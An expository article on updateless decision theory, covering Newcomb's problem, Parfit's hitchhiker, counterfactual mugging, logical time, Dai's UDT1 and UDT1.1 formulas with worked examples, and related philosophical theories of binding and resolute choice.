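# Updateless Decision Theory and Decisions Fixed in the Logical Past

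## The problems and terms behind updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent acts on the plan that looked best before it observed anything, whatever it later observes. Wei Dai (2009) set out the first version in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Philosophers, mathematicians and programmers have worked on it since, some of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit.

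Updateless decision theory (UDT) and its two older rivals, causal and evidential decision theory, give the same answer for nearly every ordinary decision. They differ in a family of contrived cases, most of which involve someone who can predict what the agent will do. In some of these cases, an agent following UDT pays money knowing it will get nothing in return. Defenders of UDT reply that the payment carries out a choice that came first. The choice did not come first in time, so their reply depends heavily on what "first" means.

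### Agents, policies and priors

In decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. Its input is all the information it has when it chooses, and its output is what it then does. Dai's agent is literally a program, with source code S. Its input X is a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is another string.

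A policy maps every input an agent might receive to an output. Suppose a woman hears a forecast of either rain or sun, and then either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home. With two inputs and two outputs, she has four policies: always carry, never carry, carry only on a forecast of rain, and carry only on a forecast of sun. Each policy covers the forecast she does not hear as well as the one she does, and much of the dispute over UDT is about this feature.

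Her prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before she observes anything. Suppose it includes a 30 per cent chance of rain. When she hears a forecast of rain and raises that figure to 80 per cent, she is updating. If she then uses the 80 per cent figure to choose between her two options, she is an updateful agent. An updateless agent instead uses the prior to find which of the four policies does best on average across both forecasts, then does what that policy prescribes for a forecast of rain.

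Both agents carry the umbrella. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) remark that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy anyway. It is in this case because neither the weather nor the forecast depends on what the agent would do about it. The two methods can give different answers when something in the world depends on what the agent *would* do, and not only on what it does. Soares and Fallenstein think policy selection is then better, because an agent that selects policies can always pick the one that updating would have produced, while an updateful agent cannot always imitate the best policy. That is true if one scores the agents by the prior, but the dispute is about whether one should.

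### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Followers of both standard theories maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two theories differ in which probabilities should be used.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best results. The agent holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect, such as a forecast somebody has already made.

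Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most prefer to learn it had performed. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, whether or not the act helps cause that outcome.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) distinguishes EDT from CDT by what each agent maximises. The EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility *given* that the act is a, while the CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention *set* the act to a. The two expressions agree when the act matters only through its effects. Sjölander says that decades of argument have produced no consensus about which is right when they disagree.

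The best-known disagreement is over Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor (a process that forms a belief about the agent's choice and acts on that belief) has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which such forecasts have been right 99 per cent of the time.

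The CDT agent takes both boxes, because the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there, and typically leaves with $1,000. The EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is inside, and typically leaves with the million.

Causal decision theorists, who take both boxes, know all this and answer that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains this reply in detail. Causal decision theorists can even grant that a rational person who expected to face the problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still maintain that taking one box is a mistake once the prediction has been made.

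In the standard version, the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so an EDT agent faces no such tension. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher with a variant that creates it. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. Once an EDT agent can see the million, leaving the $1,000 gives it no further evidence that the million is there, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Because the predictor expects this, both agents almost never see the million.

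### Paying for a ride, and paying for nothing

Many people see the transparent boxes as a trick, but the same structure looks more respectable in a story that goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and persons* (1984). A driver's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he wants to promise a stranger a reward for taking him home. He cannot lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, and that he never does what is worse for himself. So he cannot sincerely make the promise that would save him.

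Decision theorists now call this Parfit's hitchhiker, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with numbers. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay, because paying would gain her nothing more. An EDT agent would not pay either, because she already knows that she is safe, and the news that she had paid would mean only that she was $1,000 poorer. Since neither agent can honestly say that she would pay, the driver leaves both in the desert.

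The AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* attributes the difficulty to the order of events, since the sacrifice comes after the benefit. Refusing to pay is the better act by the probabilities the agent holds in the city. But evaluated from the desert, a policy of refusing is much worse than a policy of paying.

Gratitude or a sense of debt might still explain why she pays, but neither applies in the case described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, the customary name for an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and is asking for $100 because the coin came up tails. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do on tails even when the coin lands heads.

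The agent has seen the coin land tails, so she will never get the $10,000. The deal is unique, and paying will change nothing else in her life. Nor has anyone given her anything to be grateful for. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying had a higher expected payoff than a policy of refusing. Nesov also rules out a contract binding her to pay, because she first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

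The reference entry on UDT at LessWrong, the forum where Nesov and Dai published, classes these problems as dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent able to commit early would sometimes choose differently from how it chooses in the moment. Someone who sets an alarm at night and silences it in the morning is also inconsistent in this way, though for a more ordinary reason. In counterfactual mugging, agents following either standard theory refuse to pay after seeing tails, though they would have agreed to pay if asked early enough.

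What counts as "early enough" differs between CDT and EDT. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by scanning the agent and simulating her. A CDT agent asked before the scan will agree to pay, because the simulation will be an effect of her decision. If asked after the scan, she will refuse, even if she does not yet know how the coin fell. An EDT agent will agree at any point until she sees the coin, provided that she takes her decision to be correlated with the simulation's. UDT settles which earlier point to use by evaluating every choice from the prior.

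### How the theory began

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Dai's to 13 August of the same year. Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails swapped, but his interest in the idea predates Nesov's post. In 2006 he had sent a mailing list what he later called a "proto-UDT". *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) names ten sources of the idea, and counterfactual mugging is not among them. The list includes Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, logical uncertainty, and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what a person should believe on waking if a coin toss decides whether she wakes once or twice. Dai's later essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* gives reasoning of the Sleeping Beauty kind as his original reason for thinking in an updateless direction, and counterfactual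 mugging as one of the further problems that the theory seemed to solve.

Neither man was first to every part of it. In 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a case much like counterfactual mugging, which came from discussions with Joshua Von Korff. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole policies to David Gauthier in 1994.

Dai added a way of framing the question. He opens his post by complaining that Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his "timeless decision theory" soon, then asks what follows if the program S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other output Z. Most immediately, every program that runs S on X receives Y. If a predictor contains such a program, its forecast changes too, and so does whatever it does based on that forecast. The same holds for a predictor that runs a different program logically equivalent to S.

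Dai included no separate step for updating. When an input arrives, the agent does not assign zero probability to the possibilities that the input rules out. It may ignore a possibility only if its output makes no difference there. In counterfactual mugging, the agent cannot ignore the world in which the coin fell the other way, because Omega's payment in that world depends on what S returns in this one. The post does not use the name "updateless", which came later. In the post, the agent chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai revised this in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy.

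### Empirical facts and logical facts

Dai's question concerns what the program S returns on input X, which is a logical fact. Logical facts can be settled without observation, unlike empirical facts such as how a coin landed, which could have gone either way and which somebody has to check. That 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is a logical fact, and so are the value of the billionth digit of pi and the output of a given program on a given input.

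Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about logical facts, such as the billionth digit of pi. Before working out that digit, a sensible person would give each of the ten possibilities about one chance in ten. Such uncertainty fits badly into textbook probability theory, which gives every logical truth probability 1 and so leaves an ideal reasoner nothing to calculate. Yudkowsky and Soares point to mathematicians who reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Dai needed an agent that could reason this way but had no theory of how it would do so. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

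Logical facts also explain how a forecast can depend on a later choice. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory is closely related to UDT, think of an agent and an accurate model of that agent in the same way. Coincidental similarities don't create this dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

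They use the distinction to separate Newcomb's problem from a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But the lesion does not respond to what she would decide and, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, contains no model of her, so on their view she gives up a pleasure for no benefit.

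Under UDT, an agent chooses without updating on its observations, primarily empirical ones such as the result of Omega's coin flip. Whether the agent should also set aside logical facts, such as a digit of pi that Omega uses instead of a coin, is a harder question.

### Logical time

If a forecast made at noon can depend on a decision made at 6 p.m., the order of events in clock time doesn't match their order of dependence. Abram Demski proposed speaking of logical time instead, an informal ordering in which one computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result.

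His first example is a game of chess. A player thinks of moving her bishop, plays the game forward in her head, finds that she loses in a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never took place on the board, but it has a definite result. Because the real game depends on that result, it is logically later than the imagined one.

In the chess case, logical order and clock order agree, but in the hitchhiker case they differ. The driver who studies the hitchhiker's face in the desert is trying to be logically later than a decision the hitchhiker will make some hours afterward. Demski describes all prediction as an attempt to be later in logical time than the thing predicted. The logical past of a computation is everything it depends on, regardless of clock time. On this view, the hitchhiker's policy is in the logical past of both the driver's judgement and the moment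 at the cash machine when the hitchhiker does or does not pay.

Demski also gives a toy model that makes the ordering more exact. A machine proves every theorem of some formal system one after another, shortest proofs first, and a theorem's logical time is the point at which the machine proves it. This is not quite the relation suggested by the chess example, in which the imagined game affected the real one. A theorem may come early in the list and have no bearing on most of what follows.

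Demski also points out a complication in the model. A predictor that reasons with stronger axioms can find shorter proofs, so it may reach a conclusion about the agent at what looks, in the agent's weaker system, like a very early moment. The agent then concludes that the predictor is in its logical past and that it cannot influence the predictor. An observer with the stronger axioms can see that agents who act as if they controlled the predictor would do better. "Earlier" therefore has two dimensions, length of proof and strength of logic. Demski thinks these dimensions more or less merge for a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical claims and improves them as it computes longer, because in time it learns to predict what stronger systems would prove.

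Demski writes that logical time is an aid to intuition and that readers should not "take it too seriously". He wants any formal definition to come from a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a computation had an output that it may not in fact have. He leaves open whether logical time can loop, as it seems to when two players each predict the other. When a reader suggested calling it "functional time", he kept "logical" because he liked the paradox that logical truths are timeless yet proofs come in an order.

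An argument that a choice "already happened" in logical time is only as good as its account of how computations depend on one another. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein reported that no fully satisfactory account existed.

### Logically prior, determined, already known

Being logically prior, being determined and being known are easy to confuse, but adding 6288 and 1048 by hand shows how they differ. In the units column, 8 and 8 make 16, so one writes 6 and carries 1. The carried 1 is *logically prior* to the tens digit, because the tens digit depends on it. Every digit of the answer was *determined* before anyone began adding. But someone who has finished only the first column *knows* just one of the four digits.

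The same three relations apply to decisions. A decision is logically prior to an event if the event depends on it, as the contents of Newcomb's box depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns. It is determined if the facts leave only one possible result. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, whatever alternatives it considers. The agent knows its decision only if it has worked out what it will decide or has good evidence from elsewhere.

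An event can be determined without having the agent's decision in its logical past. Nesov stipulates that Omega's coin is deterministic, so the toss could have come out only one way, yet the outcome does not depend on the agent's decision, although Omega's forecast of her does.

Confusing "determined" with "known" is more harmful, because it makes deliberation look pointless. Even if the output of S is already a mathematical fact, running S is how that output comes to be what it is and how the agent finds it out. To conclude that S need not be run is a form of fatalism. According to the LessWrong entry, such an agent does not know its own actions in all possible worlds, since it deliberates in order to derive them. It may still have some idea of them, just as most people are confident they will not walk into a wall at the next opportunity.

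An agent can also learn what she is likely to decide before she finishes deliberating, without changing the logical order. In the transparent boxes problem, an agent who sees a million dollars has strong evidence that she will leave the other $1,000, because the predictor is right 99 times in 100. She may learn this while she is still thinking, but the box is full because of what her thinking leads to.

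## How to work out an updateless decision

An updateless agent reaches a decision in four steps. First, it describes the world as one or more computer programs that call the agent's own algorithm S wherever the agent makes a choice. Second, it weights those programs by its prior. Third, it works out how each possible output of S would change what the programs do. Fourth, it gives the output with the best weighted result. The procedure comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, except for a correction Dai made six months later.

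### The world as a program that calls the agent

One program calls another when it passes the other an input and uses the output. A firm's payroll program, for example, might call a tax routine. Rewriting the tax routine then changes every payslip, even though the payroll program stays the same. Dai's agent affects the world in much the same way, by determining what one routine inside a larger program returns.

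Dai treats the physical universe as a very large program that contains S. Preferences about the universe then have to be translated into preferences about how that program runs, and Dai lists doing this faithfully as an open problem, along with logical uncertainty. The problem doesn't arise in puzzles about money, because the program can end with a bank balance.

The agent may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list: P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is the record of everything that happens when a program runs, and E stands for one possible history for each program on the list. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to E as a whole. If the agent cares about each world separately, U is a weighted sum:

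U(E) = pr(P1) · u1(E1) + pr(P2) · u2(E2) + …

Here pr(P1) is the prior probability of the first program, and u1 measures how well things go when it runs. Dai also allows preferences that can't be split into a separate value for each program. For example, an agent who wanted a certain library to survive in at least one possible world would care less about the library in P2 if it survived in P1.

Dai suggests that the list cover every mathematical structure by default. He borrows this from Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all such structures exist physically, which he thinks nobody can rule out. His worked examples need only a single program with a few possible inputs.

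### Choosing a single output

Suppose S receives the input X. In Dai's first version, which he later called UDT1, the agent compares its possible outputs one at a time. For each output Y, its mathematical intuition supplies P_Y(E), the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. The agent then returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E.

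The weights in U already account for uncertainty about which world is real, so P_Y covers only logical uncertainty about how the programs would run.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the same probability as M(X, Y, E), which makes the role of the input X clearer. The agent supposes that S would return Y *if* S received X. It does not add the premise that it has received X, so worlds in which it receives something else keep their full weight. McAllister also points out that M does not require complete access to the programs' source code, only enough knowledge of the programs to form probabilities about how they would respond to the agent.

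Much of this is provisional. To keep the description simple, Dai uses a brute-force search, and he regards expected utility as a placeholder until someone works out how to handle mathematical uncertainty. The formula also doesn't specify what P_Y means for an output that S, a fixed program, will never return.

### Counterfactual mugging with numbers

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging takes the result of the coin toss as its input and starts the agent's balance at $100. Dai has Omega ask for the money on heads, but it is easier to keep the labels from *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega asks on tails.

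On tails, the program calls S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On heads, it calls a function that predicts what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Each side of the coin has a weight of one half, and the agent's utility is its final balance in dollars.

Now the coin lands tails and S has to return something. If the predictor is perfect, the final balances are as follows.

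| Output on "tails" | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The UDT1 agent compares $5,050 with $100 and pays. An updateful agent, having seen tails, compares $0 with $100 and refuses. The two agents can agree on every balance in the table and still decide differently, because only the UDT1 agent counts the heads column after seeing tails.

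Dai does not assume a perfect predictor. He says that the agent pays if paying makes a forecast of payment more likely by "a sufficiently large margin". The size of that margin follows from his numbers. Let *a* be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if the agent would pay, and *b* the probability that it forecasts payment if the agent would refuse. The expected balances are:

- Pay: ½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000*a*) = 50 + 5,000*a*
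- Refuse: ½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000*b*) = 100 + 5,000*b*

Paying is the better policy when *a* − *b* is greater than 0.01. If Omega predicts both kinds of agent with accuracy *p*, then *a* = *p* and *b* = 1 − *p*. The condition becomes 2*p* − 1 > 0.01, so paying is better whenever *p* is above 50.5 per cent. This threshold is only slightly above chance because the prize is a hundred times the price.

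The decision depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. If Omega expects everyone to pay, it is right about every agent who would pay, but it also gives the $10,000 to refusers, so the agent should refuse.

The result also depends on treating utility as equal to money. If utility is instead the logarithm of the agent's balance, and the $100 is all it has, then paying when the coin lands tails leaves it with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an updateless agent with those preferences would refuse to pay. UDT fixes the probabilities the agent uses to judge a policy, but not how much the agent values each outcome.

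### Predicting balls from an urn

Dai uses an urn containing five red and five white balls to answer the worry that an agent that never updates can't learn. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white. Scores are zero or negative, and confident mistakes get the lowest.

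The world program takes a number that encodes the order of the draws. Before each draw, it calls S with the colours drawn so far as input. The agent wants the best average score over all 3,628,800 orders. If we ignore differences between balls of the same colour, these reduce to 252 equally likely sequences of colours.

Suppose the first ball is red. A Bayesian would reason that four of the remaining nine balls are red, and would answer 4/9. The UDT1 agent keeps all 252 sequences in view and considers what S should return on the input "red". In 126 of the sequences the first ball is white, so the program never calls S on that input and the answer makes no difference to the score. Of the other 126, the second ball is red in 56 and white in 70. The agent therefore looks for the *q* that maximises

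56 log₂ *q* + 70 log₂(1 − *q*),

and finds 56/126, which is 4/9.

The same thing happens at every draw. In the sample run that Dai prints, the agent's first three answers are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8, and after the last red ball is drawn it answers 0 three times. Its total score is about −7.98, and would be the same for any order of the balls, because the probabilities it gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. An agent that ignored the draws and answered 1/2 every time would score −10.

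If an agent's output on input X changes nothing in the worlds where it does not receive X, the agent can ignore those worlds when choosing that output. They add the same constant to the weighted sum for every output, so dropping them doesn't change which output is best. Bayesian updating drops them and then divides the rest of the sum by the total weight of the worlds where the agent receives X, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

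In counterfactual mugging, the second group is the heads world. Its value depends on what the agent returns on tails, so leaving it out of the calculation changes the answer.

### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai made his repair after finding a case that UDT1 can get wrong. Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters, and nothing otherwise.

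Copy 1 runs UDT1 on the input "1". To evaluate the output A, it has to judge what S would return on the input "2" if S(1) = A. It may judge that copy 2 would then choose A as well. By the same reasoning, copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 did, so both options look worthless. This can't be right, since the copies could easily win the money by choosing differently.

Alternatively, S(1) = A may imply S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = A, so both options look worth $10. Copy 1 is indifferent and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way on the input "2" and also takes A. Both get nothing because their choices match, although each expected the other to choose differently.

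A UDT1 agent can still succeed if its mathematical intuition happens to give it the right beliefs about the other copy. Suppose that on input 1 it is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and that on input 2 it is certain that copy 1 will choose A. It then returns A on 1 and B on 2, and both beliefs come true. But this requires whoever built the intuition to have put the solution into it. If the agent instead believed on input 2 that copy 1 would choose B, both copies would choose A.

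Dai's repair is to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. He called the new version UDT1.1. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented the mapping f. The agent finds the mapping f* that maximises

Σ M(f, E) U(E),

and only then looks at its input and returns f*(X). As McAllister observes, the first calculation does not depend on any input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it.

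With two inputs and two outputs, there are four mappings to compare.

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

Now the agent doesn't need to guess what its choice on one input implies about its choice on the other, because each row specifies both. The agent discards f1 and f2.

That leaves a tie between f3 and f4, and the copies must break it the same way. If copy 1 follows f3 and copy 2 follows f4, both choose A and get nothing. If each tossed its own coin to decide between f3 and f4, they would fail half the time, just as they would if each tossed a coin to choose between A and B.

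A fixed rule, such as taking the first of the best mappings in some standard order, solves the problem as long as the rule does not depend on the copy's own number. A rule of preferring the mapping "in which *I* choose A" would lead copy 1 to choose f3 and copy 2 to choose f4. In UDT1.1 the agent sets its input aside until it has chosen a mapping, so two copies with the same code and preferences cannot diverge like this. Dai makes this claim only for such copies. Two programs written by different people might list the mappings in different orders, and then UDT1.1 alone would not ensure that they coordinate.

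LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* has a second example, in which there is no tie to break. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent may take the $10, depending on its prior. Suppose it treats its choice for the other coin result as independent of this one, and thinks it would choose $10 there with probability *q*. Asking for $10 is then worth 10*q* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so it asks for $10 whenever *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is above two thirds whichever way the coin lands, the agent chooses $10 either way, as it expected, and gets $10 when it could have had $20. A UDT1.1 agent compares "always $10" with "always $20" directly and takes the $20.

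UDT1.1's repair to UDT1 makes the search much longer. With 30 possible inputs and two outputs, a UDT1 agent compares two options for whichever input it receives, while a UDT1.1 agent compares 2³⁰ mappings from inputs to outputs, which is more than a billion. UDT1.1 defines the best policy clearly enough, but nobody could run it in this form on a problem of realistic size.

### One policy and not a pile of promises

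According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. This summarizes the agent's behavior fairly, but it can wrongly suggest that the agent makes a separate commitment for each situation and adds new ones as it goes along.

In the example of the two copies, the value of each vow in the mapping depends on the other vow. The vow "on input 1, choose A" is worth $10 if the agent also vows to choose B on input 2, and nothing otherwise. An agent that judged its vows one at a time would therefore have the same problem as UDT1.

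Separate vows would also be made at different times, based on the agent's probabilities at each time, so a vow made on Monday may conflict with one made on Friday. An agent that honoured every commitment its earlier selves made would be as gullible as the most gullible of them, since a trickster would need only one of them to agree to something foolish. A UDT1.1 agent instead uses a single prior and a single maximisation to choose its responses to all inputs at once.

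The agent also doesn't need to have done anything in advance. If it first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega asks for the $100, it can work out f* then, using its prior, and it will get the same mapping it would have got a year earlier. The choice of policy still comes first in the calculation, even though Omega has already spoken.

### Updatelessness in a causal graph

Dai's formulas combine the refusal to update with programs, copies and logical dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the refusal to update from the other elements. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for each variable, representing the rule that determines the variable's value. For an agent's act, the added node is the agent's policy.

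In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the contents of the box to the agent's act, because the agent sees the contents before choosing. A second path runs from the agent's policy through the predictor's method of forecasting to the contents. The money the agent gets depends on both the contents and the act.

Let A be the act, O what the agent has observed, and π its policy. In an updateful decision theory, the agent evaluates acts by their expected utility given its observations, E(U | A, O). In an updateless one, it evaluates policies by their expected utility without conditioning on its observations, E(U | π). In the causal versions the agent sets A or π by intervention, and in the evidential versions it conditions on A or π.

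MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both parts of the definition to act as it would have committed itself to act. If the agent evaluates policies but still conditions on seeing a full box, the million is there under every policy, so the best policy is to take both boxes. If a causal agent ignores what it sees but still evaluates acts, intervening on the act cuts its connection with the policy. The act then has no effect on the forecast, and taking both boxes again looks $1,000 better. The policy's effect on the forecast counts only when the agent both evaluates policies and stops conditioning. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, agents following the updateful theories expect to leave with $11,000, while an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box expects $990,010.

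Linking the forecast to the policy also keeps the problem consistent. If the predictor simply forecasts the act, an agent can make any forecast wrong by taking only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. The contradiction disappears if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*, which is a fact about the policy. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging already works this way, because its prediction function forecasts the output of S on one specified input.

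A decision theory can be updateful or updateless, and it can treat dependence in an evidential, causal or functional way, which makes six theories. What MacDermott and colleagues call the functional way uses interventions, as the causal way does, but on a graph that includes logical connections, so setting one agent's policy also sets the policy of anyone running the same code. To tell the six theories apart, they add a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

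| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

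Whether a theory is updateless settles the answer in the transparent problem but makes no difference in the twin problem, where neither player observes anything before choosing. An updateless causal agent still defects against its twin, because on a purely physical view its policy has no effect on the twin's. Justifying cooperation therefore requires an argument about how the twins' policies depend on each other, not just an argument for ignoring observations.

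An experimenter could in principle estimate the probabilities an updateless causal agent needs by assigning policies at random to similar agents and recording how they fare. The functional theories depend instead on what happens under a logical intervention, and nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless evidential theory, which needs only correlations, is probably an adequate substitute. It seems to differ from the functional version only on problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers doubt are well defined.

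Sources disagree about where Dai's own theory belongs in the table. *Updateless Decision Theory* classes it as evidential. MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai intended it to be evidential but prefer to class it with the functional theories, because it seems to disagree with updateless evidential theory about the smoking lesion. Dai's formula fits both readings because it doesn't specify how the mathematical intuition arrives at its probabilities.

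## Whether to keep a commitment one never made

The calculation for counterfactual mugging implies that an agent should hand over $100 after the coin lands tails. She can accept the arithmetic and still question whether it applies to her, because the coin has already landed, she promised Omega nothing, and she has only just heard of the game.

Someone might carry out a plan that now leaves her worse off for any of three reasons. She may have bound herself earlier, for instance by giving a friend the $100 with instructions to pay Omega. She may be sticking to a decision she made earlier. Or the plan may be the best one according to her prior, whether or not she ever considered it. The agent facing Omega has only the third reason, so a defence of UDT has to show that this reason is enough on its own.

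### Binding, resolve and the toxin puzzle

"Binding" can cover both the friend with orders and the made-up mind. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) distinguishes agents with extra options from agents with extra willpower. An agent with extra options can take a step now that leads directly to the outcome of a plan. An agent with extra willpower has no such step, but she later does whatever she planned.

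The ability to bind oneself can be worth a great deal. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple at 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which she values at 10. No single piece determines whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so on each offer she does better by accepting. She accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she had been able to bind herself at the start, she could have taken the first hundred pieces and stopped.

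Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with Eve's decision theory, and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham disagrees, arguing that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options. Omniscience would help her too, yet nobody excuses a theory's bad advice because an omniscient agent would have avoided the trouble. If another rule would have let Eve succeed without binding herself, her failure counts against the rule she used.

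Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) is one such rule. An agent who has settled on a plan has a reason to carry it out, even when she would choose differently coming to the situation fresh. David Gauthier (1994) defended a similar rule, but held that she should keep to the plan only while she expects to do better by keeping to it than she would have done without ever adopting it. A hitchhiker who planned to pay meets this condition in the city, because without the plan she would have died in the desert. Someone who agreed to counterfactual mugging before the toss no longer meets it after tails, because the plan now costs her $100 and will bring her nothing.

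Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows how the three grounds differ. A billionaire offers $1,000,000 to anyone who, at midnight, *intends* to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes people painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money arrives in the morning. Anyone who has been paid may then decide not to drink and still keep the money. Kavka rules out side bets, hired enforcers and hypnosis.

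The toxin puzzle would be easy if the billionaire allowed enforcers. Without them, a CDT or EDT agent can't sincerely intend to drink. She knows that by the afternoon the money will be in her account or it won't, and that either way she will have no reason to drink. She can't sincerely intend to do something she is sure she won't do. A resolute chooser can form the intention because she knows that she will act on it, and the next day she drinks because she decided to.

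An updateless agent may also drink, but her reason is that the scanner's finding depends on what she would do in the afternoon. Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. Drinking is then the better policy if it raises her chance of payment by more than one percentage point. If the scanner passed people who would back out as often as people who would drink, her best policy would be not to drink.

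Now suppose she goes to bed early and never hears of the offer. In the morning she learns that she is a million dollars richer because the scanner found that she would drink if someone asked her to. A resolute chooser has no plan to keep here, because she never made one, but an updateless agent drinks anyway. Counterfactual mugging is more demanding, since the agent who pays there doesn't have the million.

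### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham also constructs a rule that does without the earlier plan. He calls it cohesive decision theory, and it is the closest relative of UDT in academic philosophy. A decision problem, in his terms, consists of the agent's credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy maps every possible decision problem to one of its acts. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

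CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ),

where the sum runs over possible worlds wᵢ, *ic* gives the agent's initial credences and *iu* her initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder. If *ic*(wᵢ : CS) is the probability of the world conditional on her following the strategy, the theory is evidential, and there is a causal version too. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it picks out for the problem in front of her.

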